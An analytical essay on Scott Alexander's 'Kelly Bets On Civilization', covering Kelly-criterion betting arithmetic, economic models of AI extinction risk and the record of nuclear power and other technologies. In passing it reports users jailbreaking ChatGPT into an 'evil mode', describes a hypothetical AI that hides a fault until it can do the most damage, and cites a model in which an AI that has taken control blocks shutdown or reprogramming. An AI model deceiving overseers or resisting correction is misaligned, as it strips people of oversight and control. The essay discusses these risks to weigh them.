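# Scott Alexander's "Kelly Bets On Civilization": the argument against repeatedly staking everything on new technology

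## The essay and the betting rule it uses

"Kelly Bets On Civilization" is a short essay on technological risk by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He published it on 7 March 2023, a little over three months after the release of ChatGPT and a week before that of GPT-4. Alexander argues that science and technology are a very good bet, which society should take more often than it does. But he also argues that nobody should stake everything on a bet, even a very good one, and that building an AI able to destroy the world does stake everything. The title refers to the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. It is a rule for how much of one's money to stake on each of a series of favourable bets so that the money grows fastest in the long run.

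Some parts of the argument are much stronger than others. Anyone can check the casino arithmetic at its centre, but the step from a gambler's money to the survival of humanity is an analogy, and Alexander picked the odds for AI at the end as an illustration.

### Aaronson's case for waiting

Alexander was replying to *Should GPT exist?*, a post of 22 February 2023 in which the blogger Scott Aaronson asked whether large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, should exist. Aaronson is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who specializes in quantum computing. Introducing him that April on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2023) said he was spending a year as a visiting scientist at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. He therefore wrote the post while working on safety at a company that many of his correspondents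 wanted to stop. His main project there was a statistical watermark to make AI-written text detectable.

Those correspondents worried that if the companies could not control their current chatbots, they had little hope of controlling much stronger systems. Users could talk ChatGPT into an "evil mode" despite all of OpenAI's training, and Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had just spent a week professing love to a journalist and verbally attacking others.

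Aaronson admitted that curiosity was a central part of his answer, because people could for the first time talk with something that was not human. He added that a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and that, as far as he knew, it had killed none of them. He also feared that if safety advocates called every rude or confidently wrong chatbot a dangerous failure, the public would learn to dismiss their warnings before a serious failure came along. Somebody would also have to enforce a ban, which made him think of the War on Drugs.

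The passage Alexander picked up is about nuclear power. Aaronson wrote that the activists of the 1970s and 1980s fought it without "a smidgen of doubt". They could point to weapons proliferation, Three Mile Island and radioactive waste, and they saw no reason to trust an industry that vouched for its own reactors. But in Aaronson's account, they tied nuclear power up in bureaucracy and drove up its cost, which forced the world to burn more fossil fuel and created the conditions for today's climate crisis. Whether the activists deserve that much of the blame is a separate question. Aaronson also allowed that the warming might turn out to hold off an ice age, in which case the activists would have saved civilization after all. The case left him wary of anyone's detailed scenario for AI, utopian or apocalyptic.

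Aaronson acknowledged the danger. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe (an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects) that the person would accept in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. He separately estimated the actual risk from AI, also at about 2%. One of the first commenters on his post thought that no reasonable person could put the chance of doom below about 0.3, so someone with a Faust parameter of 0.02 ought to oppose AI development.

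Aaronson ended by comparing AI to an alien that had landed on Earth and had not yet drawn a weapon. He wrote, "Until we learn more, we should hold our fire," by which he meant leaving the models in use and letting the research continue.

### What Alexander grants, and his first reply

Alexander quotes the nuclear passage and agrees with it. He thinks his view is close to Aaronson's, since he reads the post as aimed mostly at people who would ban AI for spreading misinformation or upsetting its users. He then adds two examples that count against his own position. Research ethics boards, he says, have prevented a small number of deaths from unethical experiments and caused far more by delaying useful medicine. Cities also put new construction through environmental, cultural and equity reviews to prevent harm, and according to the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for more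 building, the result was homelessness and rents that the middle classes can barely pay.

Someone who accepts all of these large concessions has good reason to expect that the next campaign against a frightening technology will also be a mistake. That expectation rests on a reference class, the group of past cases people use to judge how a new case will probably go.

Alexander replies that one can also take the inside view, which means judging a case by its own details instead of by its reference class. Suppose that Osama bin Laden is starting a supervirus laboratory, and answers critics by saying that fear of progress has killed more people than progress ever did. It is fair to point to who he is and what the laboratory makes, even though his project, like almost any other, belongs to some class of things that usually turn out well.

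Alexander thinks AI could fail differently from all other technologies, which he says "fail in predictable and limited ways." When an aircraft has a fault, it crashes and everyone can see that, but a faulty AI might seem to work well and wait to do damage until it could do the most. By then there could be millions of copies with the same fault.

The bin Laden example is a little too easy, because everyone knows what he wanted and what the laboratory would be for, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about future AI systems. The example shows that a good record for technology in general cannot settle every particular case, but not that AI is one of the exceptions. "Predictable" is also too strong a word for the other technologies. Alexander's later list of failures includes chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants, and the companies that first sold them did not foresee the damage to the ozone layer.

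Alexander acknowledges the main weakness in treating AI as a special case, which is that perhaps the opponents of every technology have a story about why theirs is special. The anti-nuclear movement certainly had one. He then moves to a different argument, which he calls closer to his true objection. It requires only that the loss be total, whether or not AI fails in a peculiar way.

### The casino game

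The Kelly criterion had drawn attention a few months earlier, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and commentators accused its founder of ignoring the rule. Alexander explains it with a game. A gambler arrives at a casino with $1,000. Once a day he may stake as much of his money as he likes on a coin toss, double or nothing. He is slightly psychic and calls the toss correctly 75% of the time. Each dollar he stakes has a 75% chance of becoming $2 and a 25% chance of becoming nothing, so its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is $1.50.

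A gambler who cares only about expected value should stake everything, every day. After five days his wealth averages $1,000 × 1.5⁵, or $7,594, and no other plan has a higher average. But he has only a 0.75⁵ chance, about 24%, of calling all five tosses correctly and ending with $32,000. The other 76% of the time he is ruined, meaning he has lost everything and cannot bet again. After fifty days the average is roughly $640 billion, but it comes entirely from the one gambler in about 1.8 million who calls every toss correctly and finishes with over a quintillion dollars, which is more money than exists.

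He could instead stake $1 a day. Alexander says this leaves him with $1,008 on average after five days, but the right figure is $1,002.50, because five bets with an average profit of 50 cents each make $2.50. Alexander seems to have let the dollar compound to $7.59 and then added that to the original $1,000. The error doesn't affect his argument, since a dollar a day is too small a stake on either figure.

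Between these extremes, the gambler can stake the same fraction *f* of his money each day. A win multiplies his money by 1 + *f*, a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, and the order of wins and losses doesn't affect the result. Over a long stretch he wins about three tosses in four, so four days multiply his money by about (1 + *f*)³ × (1 − *f*). If he stakes half, that is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5, or 1.69, which is growth of about 14% a day. If he stakes a quarter, his money grows by about 10% a day. If he stakes nine tenths, four days multiply his money by about 0.69, because three wins do not make up for losing nine tenths of it once.

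The general version uses logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. Let *p* be the chance of winning and *q* = 1 − *p* the chance of losing. The long-run growth rate, meaning the average change in the logarithm of wealth per bet, is then

*g*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + *q* ln(1 − *f*)

The growth rate peaks where its slope, *p*/(1 + *f*) − *q*/(1 − *f*), equals zero, and solving for the stake gives *f* = *p* − *q*. For the psychic gambler that is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so Alexander is right that the gambler should bet half. The growth rate at that stake is about 0.131, equivalent to the 14% a day found above. It falls back to zero at a stake of about 0.84. Beyond that point the gambler gets poorer in the long run, even though every bet is in his favour and his expected wealth keeps rising with the stake up to *f* = 1.

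| Stake each day | Average after five days | Median after five days | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,002.50 | $1,003 | about 0 |
| A quarter | $1,802 | $1,831 | 10% |
| Half | $3,052 | $2,531 | 14% |
| Three quarters | $4,915 | $2,345 | 8% |
| Everything | $7,594 | $0 | total loss |

The median is the middle result, with as many outcomes above it as below. For the gambler who stakes half, it is the amount he has after four wins and one loss. His plan is not especially safe, since he has a 37% chance of being below his original $1,000 after five days, but he always has something left to bet with. As the game goes on, the probability that he is richer than a gambler who stakes any other fixed fraction approaches 100%.

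People do not find this obvious even when they are betting real money. Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave players $25 each and half an hour to bet on a coin, and told them it would land heads 60% of the time. The formula recommends staking 20% of the current balance on heads at every toss, but more than a quarter of the players went bust.

*The Kelly Criterion*, a set of notes on a Stanford University website, gives the growth rates for the two extremes. Staking nothing gives a rate of zero, and staking everything almost surely gives a rate of minus infinity, unless the coin cannot lose. Mathematicians can prove this part of Alexander's case. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, any chance of losing the whole stake, even one in a billion, rules out staking everything, whatever the prize. But the proof concerns a long series of bets. The same notes contrast Kelly with Daniel Bernoulli,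 the eighteenth-century mathematician who had used logarithms to study one-off bets, and it is not obvious whether a civilization faces a long series of bets or a one-off bet.

### From the casino to civilization

The main lesson Alexander takes from Kelly, more than the exact mathematics, is not to bet everything at once, however good the bet. He then treats the history of technology as a series of such bets. He thinks going full speed ahead with nuclear power might have caused one or two more Chernobyls, but would have prevented tens of thousands of deaths a year from fossil-fuel pollution, ended global warming and provided unlimited cheap energy. He lists leaded gasoline, chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants, thalidomide for morning sickness, and gain-of-function research on coronaviruses, which makes viruses more infectious or dangerous in order to study them, as bets that lost. (Including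 the coronavirus research assumes that it caused the Covid-19 pandemic, which many scientists dispute.) Society mostly recovered from these losses, and Alexander thinks a world that tries such things and sometimes fails is vastly better than one that never tries.

The argument depends on whether recovery is possible after a loss. A gambler who has lost half his money can keep betting, and a society that has withdrawn a drug or phased out a fuel additive can keep trying new technologies. For civilization, ruin would be extinction or a permanent collapse, with nobody left to learn from the mistake. The essay's central sentence is therefore "Pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting 100%."

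The comparison is loose here, because a casino gambler chooses how much to stake at fixed odds, while Alexander treats the stake as set by the technology, so the only choice is whether to take the bet.

He also backs away from the strict rule almost as soon as he has stated it. Every technology has some risk of destroying the world, so he does not say that one should never take such a bet. The first person to try vaccination took a tiny risk of creating a pathogen that would kill everyone, and Alexander clearly thinks vaccination was worth it. He also agrees with Aaronson that a world in which nobody ever tries to build AI, and humanity dies of something else in a century or two, would be "pretty depressing". These views are sensible, but they do not follow from Kelly's formula, under which a tiny chance of losing everything is as unacceptable as a large one. To accept vaccination and still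 worry about AI, Alexander has to consider how large each risk is.

Alexander's closing example compares two worlds. The first tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with a 50-50 chance of going well or badly. Probably a handful of people die in freak accidents and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. The second tries ten technologies like AI at the same odds. It has one chance in 1,024 of unimaginable abundance, and otherwise everyone dies. The chance is one half multiplied by itself ten times, because a single failure kills everyone and so all ten technologies have to go well.

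The odds are the same in both worlds, so the contrast between them comes entirely from what losing means. This is a fair way to illustrate the point about ruin, but the near-certainty of extinction comes from the 50-50 odds, which Alexander assumes without defending. If each of the ten gambles carried the 2% risk that Aaronson said he might accept, humanity would have about an 82% chance of surviving them all. With a risk of one in a thousand each, the chance would be 99%.

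Alexander asks only that people weigh technologies like this differently from others. He doesn't call for a ban, a pause or any other policy. He also doesn't say how small the chance of disaster would have to be before he would take the bet. He would have allowed the first vaccination, but he rejects betting on ten coin tosses. Aaronson's one-in-fifty chance of disaster falls between the two.

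## Does the rule apply when the stake is everything?

Economists argued about the limits of Kelly's rule decades before Alexander applied it to civilization, and commenters on his essay raised several of the same objections.

### Money and utility

Alexander asks readers to suppose that his psychic gambler has linear utility, so each extra dollar is worth as much to him as the last. Some commenters answered that this gambler should bet everything, every day. He would accept near-certain ruin for a tiny chance at a quintillion dollars, and anyone who would refuse that trade does not have linear utility. Kelly's stake suits a person with logarithmic utility, who values every doubling equally, so that going from $1,000 to $2,000 pleases them as much as going from $1 million to $2 million.

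The economist Paul Samuelson made this objection in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted in 2011). He conceded that a Kelly bettor would beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars", where N is the number of bets, but he saw no reason to give up his own tastes for risk on that account. A Kelly bettor can finish ahead of a bolder gambler nearly every time and still have the lower average, because when the bolder gambler does finish ahead, he is ahead by an enormous amount.

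Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defended the rule on the grounds that it gives a bettor the highest median wealth and the shortest time to reach a large target. But he also listed a bad property of the rule, that it can require huge bets when the odds are very good. For a double-or-nothing bet with a 99% chance of winning, Kelly's formula gives a stake of 98% of the bettor's wealth.

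A similar dispute took place on the forum LessWrong, where a user called SimonM argued that the rule is about more than logarithmic utility. A reply, *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, rejected most of the available defences. The reply argued that repeating the bet doesn't justify the rule, because somebody who wants the most money on average from a hundred bets gets it by going all in every time. The median is a poor guide too, because it ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are.

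Ole Peters, who developed an approach called ergodicity economics, has a more sophisticated defence. He thinks a person who lives through one sequence of bets should average over time, not over all the ways each bet might go. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* sets out this view, on which Bernoulli was unknowingly calculating a growth rate over time when he proposed logarithmic utility. The LessWrong reply objects that Peters first has to pick a quantity with a stable average over time, and that his choice looks suspiciously like taking a logarithm without justification.

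Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, studied gamblers who make a limited number of bets and want the best chance of reaching a chosen return. These gamblers' best strategies are the same ones that people with different degrees of risk aversion would choose to maximize their expected utility. Kelly's result appears in the limit of infinitely many bets. Following his rule makes a bettor's money grow fastest, but the rule doesn't establish whether he should want that.

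In January 2022, ten months before the exchange FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, for an episode of his podcast Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then offered him a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would play, and keep playing, double or nothing.

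Bankman-Fried first checked that the two Earths would not interact, since humanity might otherwise have colonized the second one anyway. He then told Cowen to "take the pure hypothetical". He never quite said yes, but when Cowen asked what chance there was that anything would be left, he replied that the game might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". After ten rounds, the average number of Earths is 1.22, and the chance that any Earth is left is 1 in 840.

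His position is stronger than it looks. Each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the last, because people buy what they need most first. But the people on a second Earth would have as much to live for as those on the first. The usual reason for thinking that utility is logarithmic therefore doesn't apply to lives, and someone who finds the game monstrous needs another reason to refuse it. One possible reason is that creating new people doesn't make up for killing existing ones.

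The collapse of FTX doesn't settle the question either. Fortune (2024) reported that Bankman-Fried overextended his trading firm, Alameda Research, on cryptocurrency bets and covered the losses with FTX customers' deposits, a fraud that sent him to prison. The forecaster Nate Silver, who had interviewed him, called him "not a very good calculator of odds". The risk of misjudging the odds is a practical reason for smaller stakes, whatever the bettor's utility function, because a bettor who has lost a fifth of his money can discover his mistake and bet less next time.

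### Small bets and large ones

Some commenters thought that Kelly's rule supported AI research. One pointed out that the research consists of many projects, such as a chess engine, an image generator and a chatbot, each a small bet. A Kelly bettor would build a little, see how it went, and raise the stake as long as the results were good. Another commenter said that refusing to build AI was the real 100% bet, because refusing makes sense only if the critics are certainly right. Kelly's formula doesn't support this claim, because a gambler who stakes nothing today can still bet tomorrow.

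Starting small is good advice if the danger rises gradually with the power of the system. Faults then show up while they still do little damage, and developers can fix them or stop. But if a fault does no harm until a system is powerful enough to act on it, a hundred trials with weaker systems would go well whether or not the fault was there. Developers would learn nothing from them about the last and largest bet. Alexander's worry about an AI that seems to work well while it waits concerns this second kind of fault.

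The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) also argue, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, that developers must get an AI's goals right on the first critical try, because an AI that had taken control would not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. ChatGPT's "evil mode" and Bing's outbursts appeared early and did little damage, which fits the gradual picture. They are weak evidence for it, though, because such early faults could appear in either case.

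Splitting a bet into small pieces helps only if people can still stop betting. Growiec and Prettner also model a world in which AI makes people steadily richer and the yearly risk of extinction rises gradually with their consumption. With the degree of risk aversion the two economists consider realistic, building the AI is never worth it, because in this scenario nobody can correct its course after it has taken over.

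### One bet or a series

If nothing else is like AI, there may be only one bet and not a series. Kelly's rule is based on long-run growth over many bets, so it would not be a reason to refuse a single one. Any reason to refuse would have to come from how bad the loss would be.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that a risk accepted as a one-off is usually followed by others. Someone who accepts a small chance of ruin because it is small has the same reason to accept the next one. Each gamble may look reasonable, but anyone who keeps taking them will eventually be ruined. How soon depends heavily on the size of each risk and how often they take one.

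| Series of gambles | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|
| Ten at 50% each | 0.1% (1 in 1,024) |
| Ten at 1% each | 90.4% |
| A hundred at 1% each | 36.6% |
| Seven thousand at 1 in 10,000 each | about 50% |
| An endless series that starts at 1% and halves each time | about 98% |

The last row is an exception to the argument. Ruin is eventually certain only if the sum of the risks grows without limit. Risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on add up to 2%, so humanity could go on gambling forever and probably survive. If the risks shrink more slowly, from 1% to a half of 1%, a third of 1%, a quarter of 1% and so on, their sum has no limit and ruin is eventually certain. Even then, it would take nearly 10³⁰ gambles for the chance of survival to fall to a half.

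So the argument about repeated gambles depends on whether people get better at handling them. Each new generation of AI systems or advance in engineering viruses could be another gamble. Someone who expects the first powerful AI to make every later technology safer is in effect assuming the last row of the table, while someone who expects competing companies to keep taking the same risk with each new model is closer to the third row.

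### A rule that forbids too much

Taken literally, Kelly's rule would have forbidden even the first vaccination, and a different argument from Taleb and colleagues has the same problem. They reason that permanent harm is infinite, and that infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. But doing nothing also carries some chance of ruin, such as from an asteroid or a plague that a new technology could have stopped. The expected loss is then infinite whether or not we adopt the technology, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either choice.

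They avoid some of this by restricting the principle to harm that could spread everywhere and never be undone. They also treat some risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. They don't apply the principle to nuclear power because they consider its harms comparatively limited and well understood, which is close to Alexander's view. They do apply it to genetically modified crops, which they want severely limited.

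Farmers have grown genetically modified crops since the 1990s without a global catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues would not be reassured, because in their view evidence of ruin always comes too late. That is a fair point about ruin, but it means very little could ever clear a technology once someone has classed it as a risk of ruin.

The alternative is to treat extinction as a very large but finite loss. The economist Charles Jones does this with a simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, published 2024 in *American Economic Review: Insights*). A planner who wants to maximize everyone's expected welfare decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed risk of killing everybody, which Jones sets at 1% or 2%. He says he made these two figures up.

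Jones gives death a utility of zero and then asks how much a year of life is worth. In the United States the usual estimate is about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If *g* is the growth rate, *δ* the yearly risk and *v*(*c*) the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, the planner should keep the AI running until

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

With logarithmic utility, *v*(*c*) is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. At a yearly risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 10, so ln *c* has to reach 4, which means consumption has to rise about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is about 67%. The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction because utility would rise from 6 to 10, and two thirds of 10 is more than 6. At a yearly risk of 2%, the right-hand side is 5, which is below today's utility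 of 6, so the planner never turns the AI on.

Jones and Kelly both use a logarithm here, but Kelly's rule would refuse the gamble however small the risk, because it counts total loss as minus infinity. Jones treats death as exactly as bad as living on about $100 a year, the consumption at which 6 + ln *c* equals zero. That is a terrible outcome, but a large enough gain in wealth can compensate for the risk of it.

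The answer also depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility has a coefficient of 1. When the coefficient is above 1, utility stays below a fixed limit however large consumption grows. With a coefficient of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, Jones's planner runs the AI for only four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

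In a second model, Jones treats the risk as a single event when people adopt AI, which is closer to Alexander's bet. Growiec and Prettner ask the same question with different assumptions, including growth of 30% a year with AI, and they prefer a coefficient of 1.5. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction that each planner would accept.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Jones (10% growth) | Growiec and Prettner (30% growth) |
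|---|---|---|
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 45% |
| 1.5 | not given | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | not given |

Jones's planner would accept Aaronson's 2% risk at a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, but would find it slightly too high at 3. For Growiec and Prettner's preferred planner, it is about seven times the acceptable maximum.

At a coefficient of 2, the risks the two models allow differ by a factor of several thousand, even though Growiec and Prettner assume faster growth. Most of the gap comes from how much each model values being alive today. In Jones's model, at that coefficient, life is better than death only above about $5,700 a year, which is more than many people in poor countries live on. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. People in their model already have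 nearly all the welfare possible, so AI can add almost nothing to it. If today's consumption were only a hundred times that level, their formula would allow a risk of about 6% at a coefficient of 1.5, instead of 0.28%.

A planner who accepts a large risk may still strongly want to reduce it. With logarithmic utility, Growiec and Prettner find that people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because at 30% growth they would be back at their old level in about seven years.

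Longer lives justify taking more risk than greater wealth does. When Jones supposes that AI would also halve the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% at a coefficient of 2, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. Giving more and more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but can raise it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate.

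All these figures rest on the assumption that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones's planner reasons that each person faces the same 10% chance of dying either way. Alexander would probably reject this, since his whole case is that a civilization can recover from losing a tenth of its people but not from losing everyone. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two cases are different, and that accounting for this could lower the risk his planner accepts.

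## What the record of past technologies shows

A planner like Jones's needs a figure for the risk, and the obvious source is the record of earlier technologies. Many of them frightened people and then did far more good than harm. Alexander accepts this but answers that none of them put everything at stake. He and Aaronson both use nuclear power as an example, and researchers have studied it closely enough to check their claims.

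### Nuclear power and its rivals

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares energy sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
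| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, where the stress of the evacuation killed far more people than radiation did. Chernobyl's toll is controversial because nobody can distinguish most of the cancers it caused from ordinary ones, and some estimates are as high as 60,000. Even a toll of 60,000 would raise the nuclear rate only to about 0.6, a fifth of the rate for gas.

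The coal figure, on the other hand, is probably too low. It is based on European plants with good pollution controls and on older research into the health effects of air pollution. Our World in Data calculates that fossil-fuel electricity kills between 1.1 and 2.55 million people a year, so Alexander's "tens of thousands" is a large understatement.

These rates leave out war. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Comparing deaths per terawatt-hour doesn't address the concerns of somebody who feared the spread of weapons more than meltdowns.

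### What the slowdown cost

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany began closing its reactors ahead of schedule. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data from power plants to estimate how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They put the social cost of the phase-out at €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the study estimated a cost of $12.2 billion and about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The Washington Examiner used that death estimate in its headline, *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. Since the published cost is lower, the earlier death estimate may also be too high, unless the economists only reduced the monetary value they assigned to each death.

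Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) make a much larger claim in a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. They found that the number of reactors grew far more slowly after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, mainly in democracies. By extending the earlier trend, they estimated that the world has 389 fewer nuclear plants than it would otherwise have had, a figure that appears in Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*. They then used satellite measurements of pollution to estimate that people have lost 318 million years of life since 1986 because those plants weren't running.

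The economists warn against taking this number literally, and they did not subtract the possible harm from accidents at the extra plants. They also found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and that such reactors have more accidents. Fear of another Chernobyl may therefore have left these countries with more dangerous reactors.

### Activists or economics

The nuclear boom was already ending in the United States before Chernobyl, but the estimate of 389 missing plants assumes that it would have continued without the disaster. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, point out that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE* lists weak demand forecasts, difficult financing and competition from coal among the industry's problems in the early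 1970s. By 1983, utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 units, nearly 45% of the capacity they had ordered. Because reactors take many years to build, new ones were still opening in the 1980s after orders had dried up, so a trend based on openings overstates the industry's health.

But activism and economics are hard to separate, because protests and new safety rules can raise costs. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that the cost of building an American plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, whereas most industries get cheaper with experience. For the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, it attributed about 30% of the rise in cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspectors and similar interference on site. Design changes, some of them also for safety,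 explain roughly another 30%. Most of the rest came from problems such as poor morale and crews without the tools or materials they needed. The containment building is only 3–4% of a plant's cost, so the shares could be different for the rest of the plant.

Opposition to nuclear power came from politicians with fossil-fuel backing as well as from activists. Makarin and colleagues found that donations from fossil-fuel companies to members of the US Congress were associated with more votes against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but not before. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became more likely to speak against nuclear power.

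Aaronson is therefore right that having fewer reactors did the world great harm, but he blames the activists too much. Alexander's picture of unlimited cheap energy is harder to defend, since American reactors were getting more expensive even before Three Mile Island.

### The bets that lost

Alexander's other examples are technologies that did serious harm before society corrected them. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies had missing or malformed limbs or other severe injuries. In 1961 two doctors, one in Germany and one in Australia, independently linked the injuries to the drug, and the company withdrew it in Germany that year. Doctors found the cause in only about four years because the injuries were so unusual and followed so soon after the mothers took the drug.

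Leaded gasoline took much longer to withdraw. It went on sale in 1923, and within two years workers making the additive had died and public health experts had warned against it. But the harm to everyone else, mainly to children's brains and adults' hearts, was spread too thinly for a doctor to detect in any one patient. The United States started to phase it out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

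In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed to limit the gases. Scientists expect the hole to close in the 2060s.

Society survived all three, as Alexander says. But leaded gasoline fits poorly with his claim that other technologies fail where everyone can see. It seemed to work well for decades while poisoning people. People could recover from it because the harm was gradual and partial, not because it was obvious.

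Alexander also calls gain-of-function research on coronaviruses "a big loss". Some commenters objected that the virus behind Covid-19 probably came from animals at a market in Wuhan, in which case the research had done no harm, though it had not helped much either. In March 2024 Alexander reviewed a $100,000 debate between Saar Wilf, founder of the forecasting project Rootclaim, who argued for a laboratory leak, and Peter Miller, who argued for a natural origin. Both judges ruled for Miller, and Alexander also found a natural origin much more likely. Some intelligence agencies still favour a laboratory accident. Even if Alexander's later view is right, the research could be a bad bet, because an enhanced virus could still escape.

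### "This one is different"

Several commenters thought the essay assumed what it had to prove. Alexander treats AI differently from nuclear power because AI could end the world, but many anti-nuclear campaigners thought nuclear power could too. A campaigner in 1975 could have made nearly the same argument, that technology is a great bet but nobody should stake the planet on it. Kelly's rule would not have shown that the campaigner was wrong about reactors.

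The commenters are right, and this is a serious gap in the essay. The casino game shows why total loss is different from smaller losses, but not which technologies risk it. Evidence can help answer that question, and many of the facts that made the campaigners wrong were available at the time. Reactor fuel is not enriched enough to explode like a bomb, and a plant holds a known amount of radioactive material. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study put the worst accident it considered at about 3,300 early deaths, followed by tens of thousands of cancer deaths. Critics thought this far too low, but even a toll a hundred times higher would not have ended civilization.

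Physicists have settled other fears of this kind. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, until calculations showed that such a fire would lose heat faster than it produced it. Later, people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years.

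Nobody has a similar calculation for AI, and no natural process has already tested the risk. This makes the fear harder to dismiss, but a lack of proof that AI is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous. A fault that gets harder to detect or correct as systems become more capable would be better evidence that AI is an exception, especially if researchers had predicted it. If developers keep finding such faults early and their repairs keep working in more capable systems, AI will look more like earlier technologies.

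### Why a clean record says less than it seems to

People looking back will always find that humanity survived its earlier gambles on technology, whether the gambles were safe or humanity was lucky. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the record as evidence of safety. But someone who has pointed a gun at his head and pulled the trigger a hundred times without dying has good reason to think the gun is empty, even though he could not have lived to see it fire.

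Civilization's survival so far is weak evidence that the next technology is safe. If a hundred past technologies had each carried a 2% risk of ending civilization, humanity would still have had a 13% chance of surviving them all, so a hundred successes cannot rule out a 2% risk from the next one. The evidence is weaker still because few past technologies could plausibly have ended the world.

Near misses are more informative, because people survive to study them. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen described one in his 1995 Nobel lecture. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. Crutzen argued that if industry had based its refrigerants on bromine, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before scientists were ready for it. He thought humanity had escaped this more by luck than by wisdom.

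### Is science as a whole a good bet?

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2024) quantitatively compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. People lose some income and health because of the pause, but it delays by a year what he calls the time of perils, when small groups become able to engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. He leaves out AI risk, partly because companies now drive AI progress and the policies he is studying mostly affect academic science.

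A simple version of his model follows a child born as the time of perils begins, and that child's own future child. Clancy estimates that a year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by 0.125% through higher income and by 0.261% through longer life. The child gets neither benefit, because discoveries take so long to reach the public. But if the child dies in the extra year of danger, both lives are lost. If *d* is the additional yearly risk of death, science is therefore worth having when

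2*d* < 0.125% + 0.261%

which means that *d* must be below about 0.19%. In the fuller model Clancy prefers, the limit is 0.12%.

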